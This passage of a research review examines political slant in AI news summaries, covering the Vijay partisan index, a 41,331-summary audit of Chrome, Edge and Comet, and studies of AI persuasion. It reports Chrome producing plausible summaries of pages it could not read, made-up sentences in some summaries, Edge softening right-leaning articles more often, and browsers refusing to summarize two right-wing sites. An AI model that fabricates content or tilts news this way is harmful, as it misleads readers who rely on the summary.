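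### Changing the instruction

The second method keeps the article the same and changes the summarizer's instruction. Vijay and colleagues asked whether a default summary, written without any instruction about politics, is closer to a Democratic or a Republican version of the same story.

The study used 20,344 articles collected through Google News and published between 2019 and 2024, with roughly 4,000 on each of five issues: abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Google's PaLM 2, each produced a default summary of every article, one with a pro-Democratic alignment and one with a pro-Republican alignment, for a total of about 244,000 summaries.

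The partisan versions contained familiar talking points. On immigration, "comprehensive" and "reform" were typical of the pro-Democratic summaries, and "security" and "fence" of the pro-Republican ones. On abortion, words such as "reproductive" and "access" were typical of the pro-Democratic summaries, and "mother" of the pro-Republican ones.

To measure which version the default resembled, Vijay and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts into groups. For each model and issue, one classifier learned to tell pro-Democratic summaries from default ones, and another to tell pro-Republican summaries from default ones. If two groups of texts are nearly alike, a classifier will do little better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of 50 percent. The more they differ, the higher the accuracy. The index is

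*P* = accuracy(Democratic vs default) − accuracy(Republican vs default).

A negative value means that the default summaries were harder to tell from the Democratic versions, and so closer to them. For Vicuna's summaries about abortion, the accuracies were 52.30 and 53.26 percent, so

*P* = 52.30 − 53.26 = −0.96 percentage points.

The table gives the index for all the models and issues.

| Issue | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 | Vicuna-7B |
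|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −4.30 | −3.51 | −2.39 | −0.96 |
| Guns | −5.21 | −1.14 | −9.49 | +1.33 |
| Healthcare | −6.14 | −2.83 | −4.14 | +0.75 |
| Immigration | −5.66 | −2.95 | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.98 | −1.87 | −2.83 | −0.53 |
| Average | −4.86 | −2.46 | −3.95 | −0.04 |

The overall average is −2.83 points, and 18 of the 20 values are negative. The most extreme, −9.49, is for PaLM 2's summaries about guns. Vicuna is a modified version of LLaMA, which had the strongest lean, but its average is practically zero. Further training can evidently change the result greatly.

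Some of the smaller values could be due to chance. With about 4,000 summaries of each kind, the standard error of a classifier's accuracy is roughly 50/√8,000, or 0.56 points. For the difference between two accuracies, it is about 0.8 points, assuming they are independent. By this rough calculation, an index within about 1.5 points of zero is compatible with no lean. All five of Vicuna's values and two of the others fall in that range, but chance can't easily explain the overall average.

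Vijay and colleagues also report that the models shared much of their partisan vocabulary, with an overlap of 55 percent for Democratic terms and 52 percent for Republican ones. These figures include comparisons of each model with itself, which always give 100 percent. Without those comparisons, the overlap falls to about 41 percent for Democratic terms and 37 percent for Republican ones.

### What the index can and cannot show

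The classifiers were only slightly more accurate than chance, which would be 50 percent. When trained and tested on summaries from the same model, they averaged 55.45 percent accuracy for the Democratic comparison and 57.99 percent for the Republican one.

There are two likely reasons for this. The classifiers may have been too weak to detect differences that a person would notice, which is plausible given how distinctive some of the vocabulary was. Or the models may often have ignored the political instruction and written almost the same summary three times. In that case, a small index could mean that a model followed instructions poorly, not that its default summaries were neutral.

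The index also depends on the partisan versions as much as on the default. A model's default summary of the rent article could be balanced, while its pro-Democratic version adds a mild sentence about renters and its pro-Republican version is a tirade against socialism. The classifier would recognize the tirade much more easily, making the index negative even though the default favours neither party. Kennedy and colleagues found that even newer models differ in how well they write left-leaning and right-leaning summaries on request, so the two versions are unlikely to be equally far from the centre.

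Differences in length are unlikely to explain the result. LLaMA's pro-Republican summaries were longer than its pro-Democratic ones, and so further from the default length, which might have made them easier to recognize. But PaLM 2's pro-Democratic summaries were longer than its pro-Republican ones, and its index was still clearly negative.

A more serious problem is the choice of articles. Vijay and colleagues report how many articles they collected and how long they were, but not how many came from outlets on the left or the right. A faithful summary of a left-leaning article will naturally resemble a pro-Democratic summary of it. Suppose a classifier can tell a default summary from a partisan one 52 percent of the time when the article already leans that party's way, and 64 percent of the time when it leans the other way. If 60 percent of the articles lean left and 40 percent lean right,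 the accuracies are

Democratic vs default: 0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 64 = 56.8 percent

Republican vs default: 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 52 = 59.2 percent,

and the index is −2.4. These numbers are invented, but they show that a moderately unbalanced collection could produce an index close to the published average without the summarizer adding any slant.

Choosing articles that represent every side is a partial remedy. *When Bigger Isn't Better* included only events that outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right had all covered, but the models still under-represented centrist views and over-represented partisan ones. Vijay and colleagues' index can't detect this kind of distortion, because if a default summary moved equally toward the Democratic and Republican versions, both accuracies would fall and the difference between them could stay the same.

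*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* made another improvement by replacing the model-written partisan versions with real articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The neutral summaries by Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT were mostly about equally similar to both sides' articles. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right than the other models', by 0.14 standard deviations at most, and the other three did not differ significantly from one another. Real articles also differ in style and in the facts they include, so a summary's similarity to one side's coverage does not reflect politics alone.

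Both original studies tested older models, so their results may not apply to summarizers in use today. Zhou and Tan's four systems predate LLM products, and newer models have replaced all four models that Vijay and colleagues tested. Google's PaLM 2 produced the most extreme Democratic value in Vijay and colleagues' table, while its successor, Gemini, was the model closest to the right in the comparison with real articles. The two measures are too different to establish that Google's models moved to the right, but results for one generation of a company's models are a poor guide to the next.

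## What 41,331 browser summaries showed

Browser summarizers are harder to study than a language model on its own, because researchers can't see their instructions and have to use them as a reader would. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia and colleagues had a script open live news pages in Chrome, Edge and Comet, run each browser's standard summary function and save the result. They collected summaries of the same 13,777 articles from each browser, 41,331 in total. The browsers left most of the articles' slant in place, reduced a substantial part of it and seldom added any. However, Edge softened right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones.

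### Collecting the summaries

The articles appeared between January 2024 and June 2025, a period that includes a presidential election, Donald Trump's criminal trial in New York and the start of his second term. They came from 15 American outlets, which the researchers grouped using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check:

- **Left:** MSNBC, the *New York Times*, CNN, NBC News and the *Guardian*'s site.
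- **Centre:** the Associated Press, Reuters, The Hill, Forbes and CBS News.
- **Right:** Reason, The Free Press, the *Wall Street Journal*, OANN and Fox News.

The left and right groups differ in how far their outlets are from the centre. Outlets counted as partisan if they scored more than 3.5 points from the centre. CNN, NBC News and the *Guardian* only just qualified, at 3.6 points to the left, and MSNBC was the furthest left at 6.4. Fox News and OANN were about 8 points to the right.

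For each outlet, the researchers randomly picked 1,000 articles with political headlines. They collected the summaries between 16 February and 19 March 2026, starting a new conversation for each article so that one summary could not influence the next. They sent all requests through one American IP address and used subscriptions to give the browsers access to paywalled articles.

Chrome sometimes wrote a plausible summary of an article it couldn't read because a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, was blocking the page. The researchers took screenshots to find and discard these summaries. They kept the 14,365 articles that all three browsers had summarized properly, then dropped 185 very short ones and 403 that were only videos or podcasts.

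Because every browser summarized the same articles, differences between their summaries can't come from differences in the news. But the articles were seven to 27 months old when they were summarized, so the models' training data may have included how some of the stories ended. They might summarize breaking news differently.

### Labelling slant

The LLM judge, GPT-5.2, labelled each article and each summary separately, using the same instructions for both. It rated ideological bias on a five-point scale and stance toward each party on a three-point scale.

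Two people also labelled 25 articles and their 75 summaries. They agreed on 79 percent of the ideological labels, and GPT-5.2's labels matched one person's on 80 percent. Most of the model's mismatches were by a single step. On stance, its labels matched that same person's in 92 percent of cases for Democrats and 82 percent for Republicans.

These are decent results, but 100 texts is a small sample. If the texts were independent, the margin of error on the 80 percent figure would be about 8 points. The published figures also combine articles with summaries, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2 was worse at recognizing slant in short texts.

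When rating ideological bias, GPT-5.2 had to ignore viewpoints that an author merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. This instruction could make summaries look more neutral. Suppose a columnist writes, "The rent cap will wreck the state's housing market," and a summarizer turns this into "The columnist argues that the rent cap will wreck the state's housing market." The argument is just as harsh, but the summary now describes it as someone else's view, so GPT-5.2 could reasonably label the column right-leaning and the summary neutral. It is unclear how much of the measured softening comes from this. It would matter most for opinion pieces, which the published results don't separate from news reports.

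To test whether the labels changed more in one direction than the other, Xia and colleagues used two standard methods. For measures with several levels, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the changes by size and checks whether the decreases outweigh the increases. For yes-or-no measures, McNemar's test ignores the pairs that didn't change and calculates

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*),

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of changes in each direction. For example, the average browser turned about 2,350 negative articles into neutral summaries and about 620 neutral articles into negative ones. That makes χ² about 1,000, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers also used a correction that makes the threshold stricter when a study runs many tests. With this many articles, though, the sizes of the effects are more informative than their significance.

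### Accuracy by browser

On average, the source article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent were unverifiable. These results are better than the BBC and EBU's audit of chatbots might suggest, but browser summarizers don't have to search for the article.

Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3 percent, followed by Comet at 83.4 percent and Chrome at 76.6 percent. Comet's summaries were entirely accurate 42.1 percent of the time, compared with 25.3 percent for Edge and 12.1 percent for Chrome.

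The outlet's politics made almost no difference to the accuracy of the summaries. In Edge, for example, accuracy was 88.5 percent for left-leaning outlets, 88.4 for centrist ones and 88.0 for right-leaning ones. Fox News had the least accurate summaries of any outlet, at 79.0 percent, but the *Guardian* was next at 79.6. The libertarian magazine *Reason* had the most accurate, at 87.0.

GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, which matched human labels for 94 percent of 880 sentences. Of those sentences, a person found 163 that the article contradicted or did not support. The largest group was 51 attribution errors, which often came from merging two people's statements. Another 19 sentences added correct background that was not in the article.

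Nine sentences were made up, each in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained a made-up sentence. One such sentence gave "security concerns" as Trump's reason for not naming the cities where immigration raids would take place, although the article gave no reason. The researchers did not check whether such errors tended to help one party.

### How often the browsers softened slant

The judge labelled 2,919 articles as left-leaning, 2,477 as right-leaning and 8,381 as neutral. The table shows how often articles with each kind of slant received a more neutral summary. A change from far right to moderately right also counts as more neutral.

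| Slant of the article | Number of articles | Edge (%) | Chrome (%) | Comet (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 34 | 30 | 21 | 28.3 |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 53 | 28 | 19 | 33.3 |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 37 | 38 | 30 | 34.9 |
| Unfavourable to Democrats | 2,136 | 37 | 33 | 30 | 33.3 |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 53 | 40 | 31 | 41.2 |
| Unfavourable to Republicans | 4,203 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 22.6 |

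On average, 94.7 percent of ideologically neutral articles received neutral summaries, and the other 5.3 percent gained a slant. The study's headline figure for added slant is 2.6 percent, apparently because it is the average of the shares that moved left and right, not their sum.

Edge had the highest accuracy but also changed the politics of right-leaning articles the most.

### Totals and individual changes

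The percentages above track individual articles. The study also reports how many articles and summaries had each label, and these totals give a rather different picture of the browsers.

| Texts | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 | −442 |
| Edge | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 | −890 |
| Comet | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 | −197 |
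| Chrome | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 | −161 |

The last column is the number of right-leaning texts minus the number of left-leaning texts. For the articles, this is 2,477 − 2,919 = −442, so the original collection leaned slightly left. Edge doubled the imbalance to −890. Comet and Chrome reduced it to −197 and −161, which put their summaries slightly to the right of the articles overall.

Comet summarized 2,477 right-leaning articles and produced 2,469 right-leaning summaries, yet it softened 19 percent of the right-leaning articles, or about 470. Some of the far-right articles may have received moderately right summaries, which still count as right-leaning, but only 199 articles were far right. So at least 260 or so right-leaning articles must have received summaries that were not right-leaning, and nearly as many neutral or left-leaning articles must have received right-leaning ones.

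Comet may have softened some articles and sharpened others, but the same numbers could arise if it changed nothing and the judge was inconsistent.

### How labelling errors can look like softening

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 articles, 200 lean right and 800 are neutral, and the summarizer preserves slant perfectly. The judge recognizes 80 percent of right-leaning texts and labels the rest neutral. It also mislabels 5 percent of neutral texts as right-leaning. It therefore labels 200 articles as right-leaning, 160 correctly and 40 by mistake.

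The judge then labels the summaries, making new errors at the same rates. Of the 160, it now calls 20 percent neutral. Of the 40 that were neutral all along, it now calls 95 percent neutral. The number of articles that appear to have lost their slant is

0.20 × 160 + 0.95 × 40 = 32 + 38 = 70.

An audit using this judge would report that the summarizer softened 35 percent of right-leaning articles, even though it softened none. The judge is right about 92 percent of all texts, so its errors would be easy to overlook.

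The total reveals the problem. Among the 800 articles that the judge labelled neutral, 40 lean right and 760 don't, so the number that appear to gain a slant is

0.80 × 40 + 0.05 × 760 = 32 + 38 = 70.

The judge labels 200 summaries as right-leaning, the same number as before. Real softening would lower that number, while random errors move texts in both directions.

A judge that misreads an article will often misread its summary for the same reason, so there is less false softening in practice than in this example. Random error alone also doesn't explain the actual results. The average browser softened about 1,650 slanted articles but gave slanted summaries to only about 440 neutral ones, so most of the softening is probably real.

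The effect is much less certain for Comet. The number of slanted texts, left and right combined, fell by 36 percent in Edge, 18 percent in Chrome and 5 percent in Comet. Comet reduced the number of far-right texts from 199 to 140, but there is little sign that it made right-leaning news more neutral overall.

Totals can mislead too. If a summarizer softened 300 right-leaning articles and slanted 300 neutral ones to the right, the totals would stay the same, though 600 summaries would misrepresent their articles. It is also impossible to tell from the totals whether the judge consistently misses slant in short texts. Kennedy and colleagues found that most LLM judges overuse "centre", and if GPT-5.2 does so more for summaries than for articles, all three browsers will seem more neutral than they are. This bias would not easily explain the large gap between Edge and Comet, since the same judge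 labelled both.

### Why criticism of Republicans survived more often

All three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41.2 versus 22.6 percent on average). For Democrats, the two rates were nearly equal. All three also softened criticism of Democrats significantly more often than criticism of Republicans. Xia and colleagues suggest that this apparent bias in favour of Democrats comes at least partly from the articles.

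The researchers read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Praise often came through a positive frame or a one-sided choice of quotations, which a summarizer can easily lose. Criticism was more often part of the article's substance. Articles hostile to Republicans tended to focus on that criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans. The labels fit this account, since 27 percent of the articles unfavourable to Democrats were also favourable to Republicans, while 14 percent of those unfavourable to Republicans were also favourable to Democrats.

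The results for Trump's legal cases also support the explanation. A criminal conviction is bad news for a politician even when it is described neutrally. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that a summary softened an article's stance toward Republicans were about one-seventh as high for this topic as for miscellaneous news.

But the overlap between praise and criticism probably can't explain the whole difference. Suppose the browsers softened *x* percent of articles that only criticized a party and *y* percent of those that also praised the other party, whichever party it was. To match the published rates, *x* and *y* must satisfy

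0.73*x* + 0.27*y* = 33.3 for criticism of Democrats

0.86*x* + 0.14*y* = 22.6 for criticism of Republicans,

which gives *x* ≈ 11 and *y* ≈ 93. The browsers would have had to soften nearly all the mixed articles and hardly any of the others, which seems implausible. The labels may miss some side themes, though, so this is only a rough check.

Labelling errors may also explain part of the difference, because they affect rare labels more. There were 8,739 articles that were neutral toward Republicans. If the judge had wrongly labelled 2 percent of them as favourable and another 2 percent as unfavourable, each group would contain about 175 mistakes. That is 21 percent of the 835 favourable articles but only 4 percent of the 4,203 unfavourable ones. The judge would not repeat most of these mistakes when labelling the summaries, so the browsers would seem to have softened praise more than criticism.

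The totals suggest that this matters. The table shows the number of unfavourable texts for every favourable one.

| Texts | Toward Democrats | Toward Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Comet | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Chrome | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Edge | 2.3 | 7.2 |

By this measure, Comet and Chrome barely changed the balance of coverage of Republicans, despite softening praise of them more often. Edge made the balance clearly worse for Republicans. All three browsers improved the balance for Democrats, so some tilt in the Democrats' favour remains, though it is fairly small in Comet and Chrome. The ideological labels for those two browsers moved slightly to the right, so it is hard to say that either favours a party.

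A swap test would be more decisive. Researchers could put articles and their party-swapped versions on web pages and have the browsers summarize both.

### Edge and right-leaning articles

Edge softened 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. Differences between the articles can't easily explain this gap, because Chrome and Comet summarized the same articles without a similar imbalance. Chrome softened 28 percent of right-leaning articles and 30 percent of left-leaning ones, and Comet softened 19 and 21 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant.

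The researchers also fitted a regression that adjusted for the topic, the outlet's leaning and the article's length. The ratio of the odds of softening a right-leaning article to the odds of softening a left-leaning one was about five times as high in Edge as in Chrome.

The right-leaning articles were more extreme, which could affect the comparison because Edge might soften strong language from either side. The judge labelled 199 articles as far right and only 15 as far left. But even if Edge softened all 199, it must also have softened about 49 percent of the moderately right-leaning articles.

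To find out what Edge was doing, Xia and colleagues compared the three browsers' summaries of 15 articles. In some cases, Edge described a pro-Republican argument in much more detached language than Comet did. They also noticed that Edge usually introduced its output as a "clear, concise summary", but replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 3.5 percent of cases. It did this for 6.6 percent of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9 percent of those favourable to Democrats.

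That gap is too large to be chance, and it suggests that Edge treated pro-Republican articles as more in need of neutralizing. The word appeared in far too few summaries to account for the 53 percent. It also doesn't show whether the cause was the model, Microsoft's instructions or something else in the product. The researchers used an institutional subscription only for Edge, because they needed its higher usage limits, and they don't say whether the free version behaves the same way.

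Softening itself does not seem to depend on a browser's design. In *What Stays and What Goes*, a short conference paper, Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi (2026) wrote their own summarization instructions and tested chatbots with them. According to Xia and colleagues, the summaries were less ideologically biased than the original news and differed between liberal and conservative outlets. If chatbots also soften news under a researcher's instructions, the tendency probably comes at least partly from the models. The large differences between Edge and the other browsers show that the browser still matters.

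These results also differ from those of Vijay and colleagues, who found that older models' default summaries were closer to Democratic versions than to Republican ones. Summaries from Comet and Chrome showed no such lean on the ideological scale. The two studies used different models and measures, so the difference does not prove that summarizers have become more balanced.

### Differences between outlets and topics

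The browsers were most likely to soften articles that went against the usual politics of the outlet that published them. Summaries were more neutral than the article for 62 percent of right-leaning articles from left-leaning outlets, compared with 42 percent of those from centrist outlets. When summaries of neutral articles weren't neutral, they tended to lean the same way as the outlet. About 9 percent of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries, and only 1 percent received left-leaning ones. For neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6 percent received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones.

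A summarizer that recognized the outlet's name might behave like this, and Park and Kim's experiments make that plausible. But labelling errors would produce the same pattern. A right-leaning label is more likely to be wrong on a CNN article than on a Fox News article, and a judge that mislabels an article is unlikely to make the same mistake on its summary. Removing the outlet's name and logo from the page would help separate the two explanations.

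Topics differed too. Xia and colleagues calculated a partisan shift for each one:

shift = (L→N − R→N) + (N→R − N→L).

L→N is the percentage of left-leaning articles with neutral summaries, N→R is the percentage of neutral articles with right-leaning summaries, and so on. A positive result means that the summaries moved to the right. For immigration, the result is

(16 − 36) + (2 − 10) = −28,

a clear move to the left. News about gender and diversity programmes also moved left, with a shift of −17, as did news about abortion, with −13. News about guns, religion, the economy and the Middle East moved to the right.

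The researchers point out that this roughly follows "issue ownership", the idea that voters associate certain issues with one party. Summaries moved left on several issues associated with Democrats and right on several associated with Republicans. Immigration, traditionally a Republican issue, is the main exception. Some of these topics had few articles, including 162 on guns and 188 on abortion, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a browser that looks balanced overall could tilt in opposite directions on different issues, and someone who mainly reads about immigration would see a different tilt from the overall average.

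### Less anger, but sometimes more fear

The browsers reduced anger more than they reduced any kind of political slant. On average, they reduced the anger in 56.1 percent of angry articles (73 percent for Edge, 53 for Chrome and 42 for Comet) and added anger to only 2.3 percent of articles without it. They also removed the negative tone from 34.8 percent of negative articles and added one to 8.8 percent of the others.

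The pattern was different for fear, which the browsers reduced in 21.2 percent of the articles that expressed it and introduced in 11.7 percent of those that didn't. In Comet, the two rates were almost the same, at 17 and 14 percent. For immigration, the browsers introduced fear at a slightly higher rate than they reduced it (22 versus 17 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

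The researchers read 70 articles whose summaries were more fearful than the originals in all three browsers, and found that compression was usually the cause. An MSNBC article, for instance, spent 20 paragraphs on a proposal to send Americans cheques from savings made by DOGE, the government cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk. It built its case gradually, with calculations and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened with the conclusion that the cheques were almost certainly not coming. Every fact in them came from the article, but they left out most of its qualifications. Such a summary can be harder on a politician than the article was, even when the summarizer usually softens the news.

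### Sites that the browsers would not summarize

None of these figures include Breitbart or ZeroHedge. Xia and colleagues considered both sites but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages, even though the articles were accessible. On Breitbart pages, for example, Comet cited the user's or their organization's settings as the reason.

The reason for the refusals is unknown. The companies may have blocked the sites because of their poor reputation for accuracy, or the sites may have objected to AI companies using their articles. Whatever the reason, readers of two prominent right-wing sites could not get a summary, and an audit that compares articles with summaries can't count this as unequal treatment.

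The omission could also affect the other results. At 1,000 articles per outlet, the two sites would have added as many as 2,000 articles, many of them presumably right-leaning, to a study that had 2,477 right-leaning articles. The published rates therefore apply to the part of the right-leaning press that the browsers would summarize. The researchers did not test a wider list of sites for refusals, so the browsers may also refuse some far-left sites.

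## Whether slanted summaries change readers' views

Some argue that slanted summaries do political harm because many people read them, and regular readers encounter the small slant in each one again and again. Few readers open the source article, so they rarely see what would correct the slant. Because a handful of companies' models run most summarizers, different products may all push their users in the same direction.

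Surveys and browsing records support fairly well the claims about how widely people read summaries and how often they leave the sources unopened. The evidence that products slant in the same direction is mixed. Products can differ considerably, as Edge softened right-leaning articles far more often than Comet did. If two products lean in opposite directions, their effects on the electorate will partly cancel out.

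Different companies' models seem to lean the same way in a related task, editing social media posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), LLMs edited posts on disputed topics and changed their stance even when told to preserve the meaning. Several models, for instance, made posts more favorable to gun control and less favorable to the death penalty. In simulations based on real social networks, these small changes gradually shifted the opinions of whole communities. But simulated people change their minds according to rules that researchers choose, so the effect of slanted text on real readers still needs to be studied.

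### Opposite summaries of the same material

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people slanted and neutral summaries of the same political news and compares their opinions afterwards. A similar project at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines how models' summaries change the lean, framing and facts of news about Israel and Palestine, and uses surveys to study how this affects people's perceptions of antisemitism and Islamophobia. No results seem to be public yet.

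The closest published study tested summaries about health rather than political news. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some people saw only these results. Others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries added no new information, so they could influence people only through selection and emphasis.

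Compared with no summary, the benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The attitudes of people who read opposite summaries of the same 12 results therefore differed by almost 0.8 points. The harm summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while the benefit summaries had no significant effect on either.

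Xu and colleagues did not ask people whether the summary seemed one-sided, but people trusted both kinds of summary about equally. The summary still affected people's attitudes even though the opposing evidence was on the same page. The researchers measured attitudes immediately, so the effect may have faded within days. The two summaries of the rent bill are about as one-sided as those in the study, but real summaries are often milder.

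Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested a milder slant in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for more academic representation of ethnic minorities. One group read Wikipedia's accounts, another read accounts that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request, and two more read accounts that GPT-4o wrote with a liberal or a conservative slant. All the accounts were factually accurate.

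Everyone then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) reports an average of 3.47 after the Wikipedia accounts and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default ones. The liberal versions moved liberals, moderates and conservatives to the left, while the conservative versions mainly moved people who were already conservative.

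A tenth of a point is only 2.5 percent of the scale. Wikipedia isn't necessarily neutral either, so the experiment shows that the two texts had different effects, but not which of them was slanted. The researchers chose obscure events, and Karell told Dolan that they would probably have found no effect with famous ones like the September 11 attacks. If the same is true of news, a slanted summary of a state rent bill could influence readers more than one about Donald Trump.

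Figures about other people's opinions may themselves influence readers. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 144 people viewed simulated online discussions of political topics. Participants conformed more with the majority when they saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The poll in the first summary of the rent bill, in which 54 percent of residents favoured a cap, might have a similar effect.

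### Indirect evidence from headlines and television

People often read headlines, like summaries, instead of the article. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that a misleading headline can affect what people remember even when they read the article. Details that fitted the headline were easier to recall than details that didn't. A summary at the top of a page could have the same effect, although the experiments did not use AI summaries.

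*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. The estimate supports the idea that slanted news can change votes, but it's a poor guide to how much slanted summaries affect readers. A television channel chooses its stories and presenters and may have a viewer's attention for hours, whereas a summarizer condenses someone else's article into a few sentences.

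### Conversations with biased chatbots

There is much more research on chatbots than on summaries. Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans play a city mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. The participants then discussed their budgets with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without being told that it might be biased.

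Republicans who talked with the liberal version increased education's share by an average of 5.0 percentage points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points and gave veterans' services 5.5 points more. Fifty-four percent of the people who talked with a biased version recognized the bias. They seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

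The biased versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but framed the budget differently. The conservative version, for example, talked more about security. This result is relevant to summarizers because they can frame news in the same way. But the setting was very different. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, while someone who clicks "summarize" is asking what an article says.

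Chatbots can also influence people without being told to take a side. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues recruited 935 registered voters when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the presumptive presidential nominees. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. All three models favoured Biden, although the researchers had not told them to persuade anyone.

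Before and after the conversation, each voter divided 100 points between the candidates. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. A control group of 240 people wrote down their political thoughts instead of talking with a model. Compared with that group, the increase was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. Most of the movement came from neutral voters and Trump supporters, although some of Trump's supporters reacted against the chatbot and became more committed to him.

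Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but this probably exaggerates how many people would have voted differently. Potter and colleagues counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so a participant who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new vote for him.

Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found an effect of similar size for policies. Voters who discussed a policy with an LLM moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward the model's position. In all these experiments, though, researchers had people hold a political conversation. A chatbot can respond to objections and offer new arguments, which a summary can't do.

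### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks for eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other users had the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

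The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert argument may have had no effect on that vote.

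Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few opportunities to influence users. It brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned. This problem hardly applies to news summaries, because someone who asks for a summary of an election article has already chosen to read about politics, and any such summary can be slanted.

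The covert arguments also had little effect on people who did receive them. Velez and colleagues estimate it at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. When the chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A news summary may be just as short, but it is often all that a person reads about an event.

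These results weaken the argument that the effects of small slants add up. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but they did not change their minds more. But the chatbot raised the subject with each user an average of only two or three times in eight weeks. Someone who reads several political summaries a day could see hundreds in that time, and nobody has tested the effect of that many.

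A summarizer's slant is also likely to be less focused than the chatbot's. The chatbot always argued for the same side of one policy with each user, whereas the browser summaries shifted left on immigration and right on the economy. The views of a reader who sees summaries on both topics may not move consistently in either direction.

Although the arguments were covert, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were less willing to recommend it. A company that deliberately slanted its summaries might therefore lose customers. An accidental slant might be too weak for people to notice, but also too weak to persuade them.

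Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points to the same gap between experiments and ordinary life. In a recent experiment, AI models changed people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but he finds no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. That is reassuring about large effects, though small ones would be very hard to detect.

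### Summaries of posts on Weibo

*Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* looks for effects of AI summaries on Weibo, a large Chinese social network. In 2024, Weibo introduced summaries of users' posts for some trending hashtags but not others, and the study compares the two groups. A language model scored the sentiment of each text, usually between −2 (negative) and 2 (positive).

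The summaries were much more cheerful than the discussions. Across 2,421 hashtags, the average score was 0.39 for all the posts, 0.45 for the posts Weibo's system selected to summarize, and 1.04 for the summaries themselves, so most of the distortion came from the writing rather than the choice of posts.

To see whether the summaries influenced later posts, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They compared the change in sentiment over time for hashtags with summaries with the change for hashtags without them:

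effect = (after − before, with summaries) − (after − before, without summaries).

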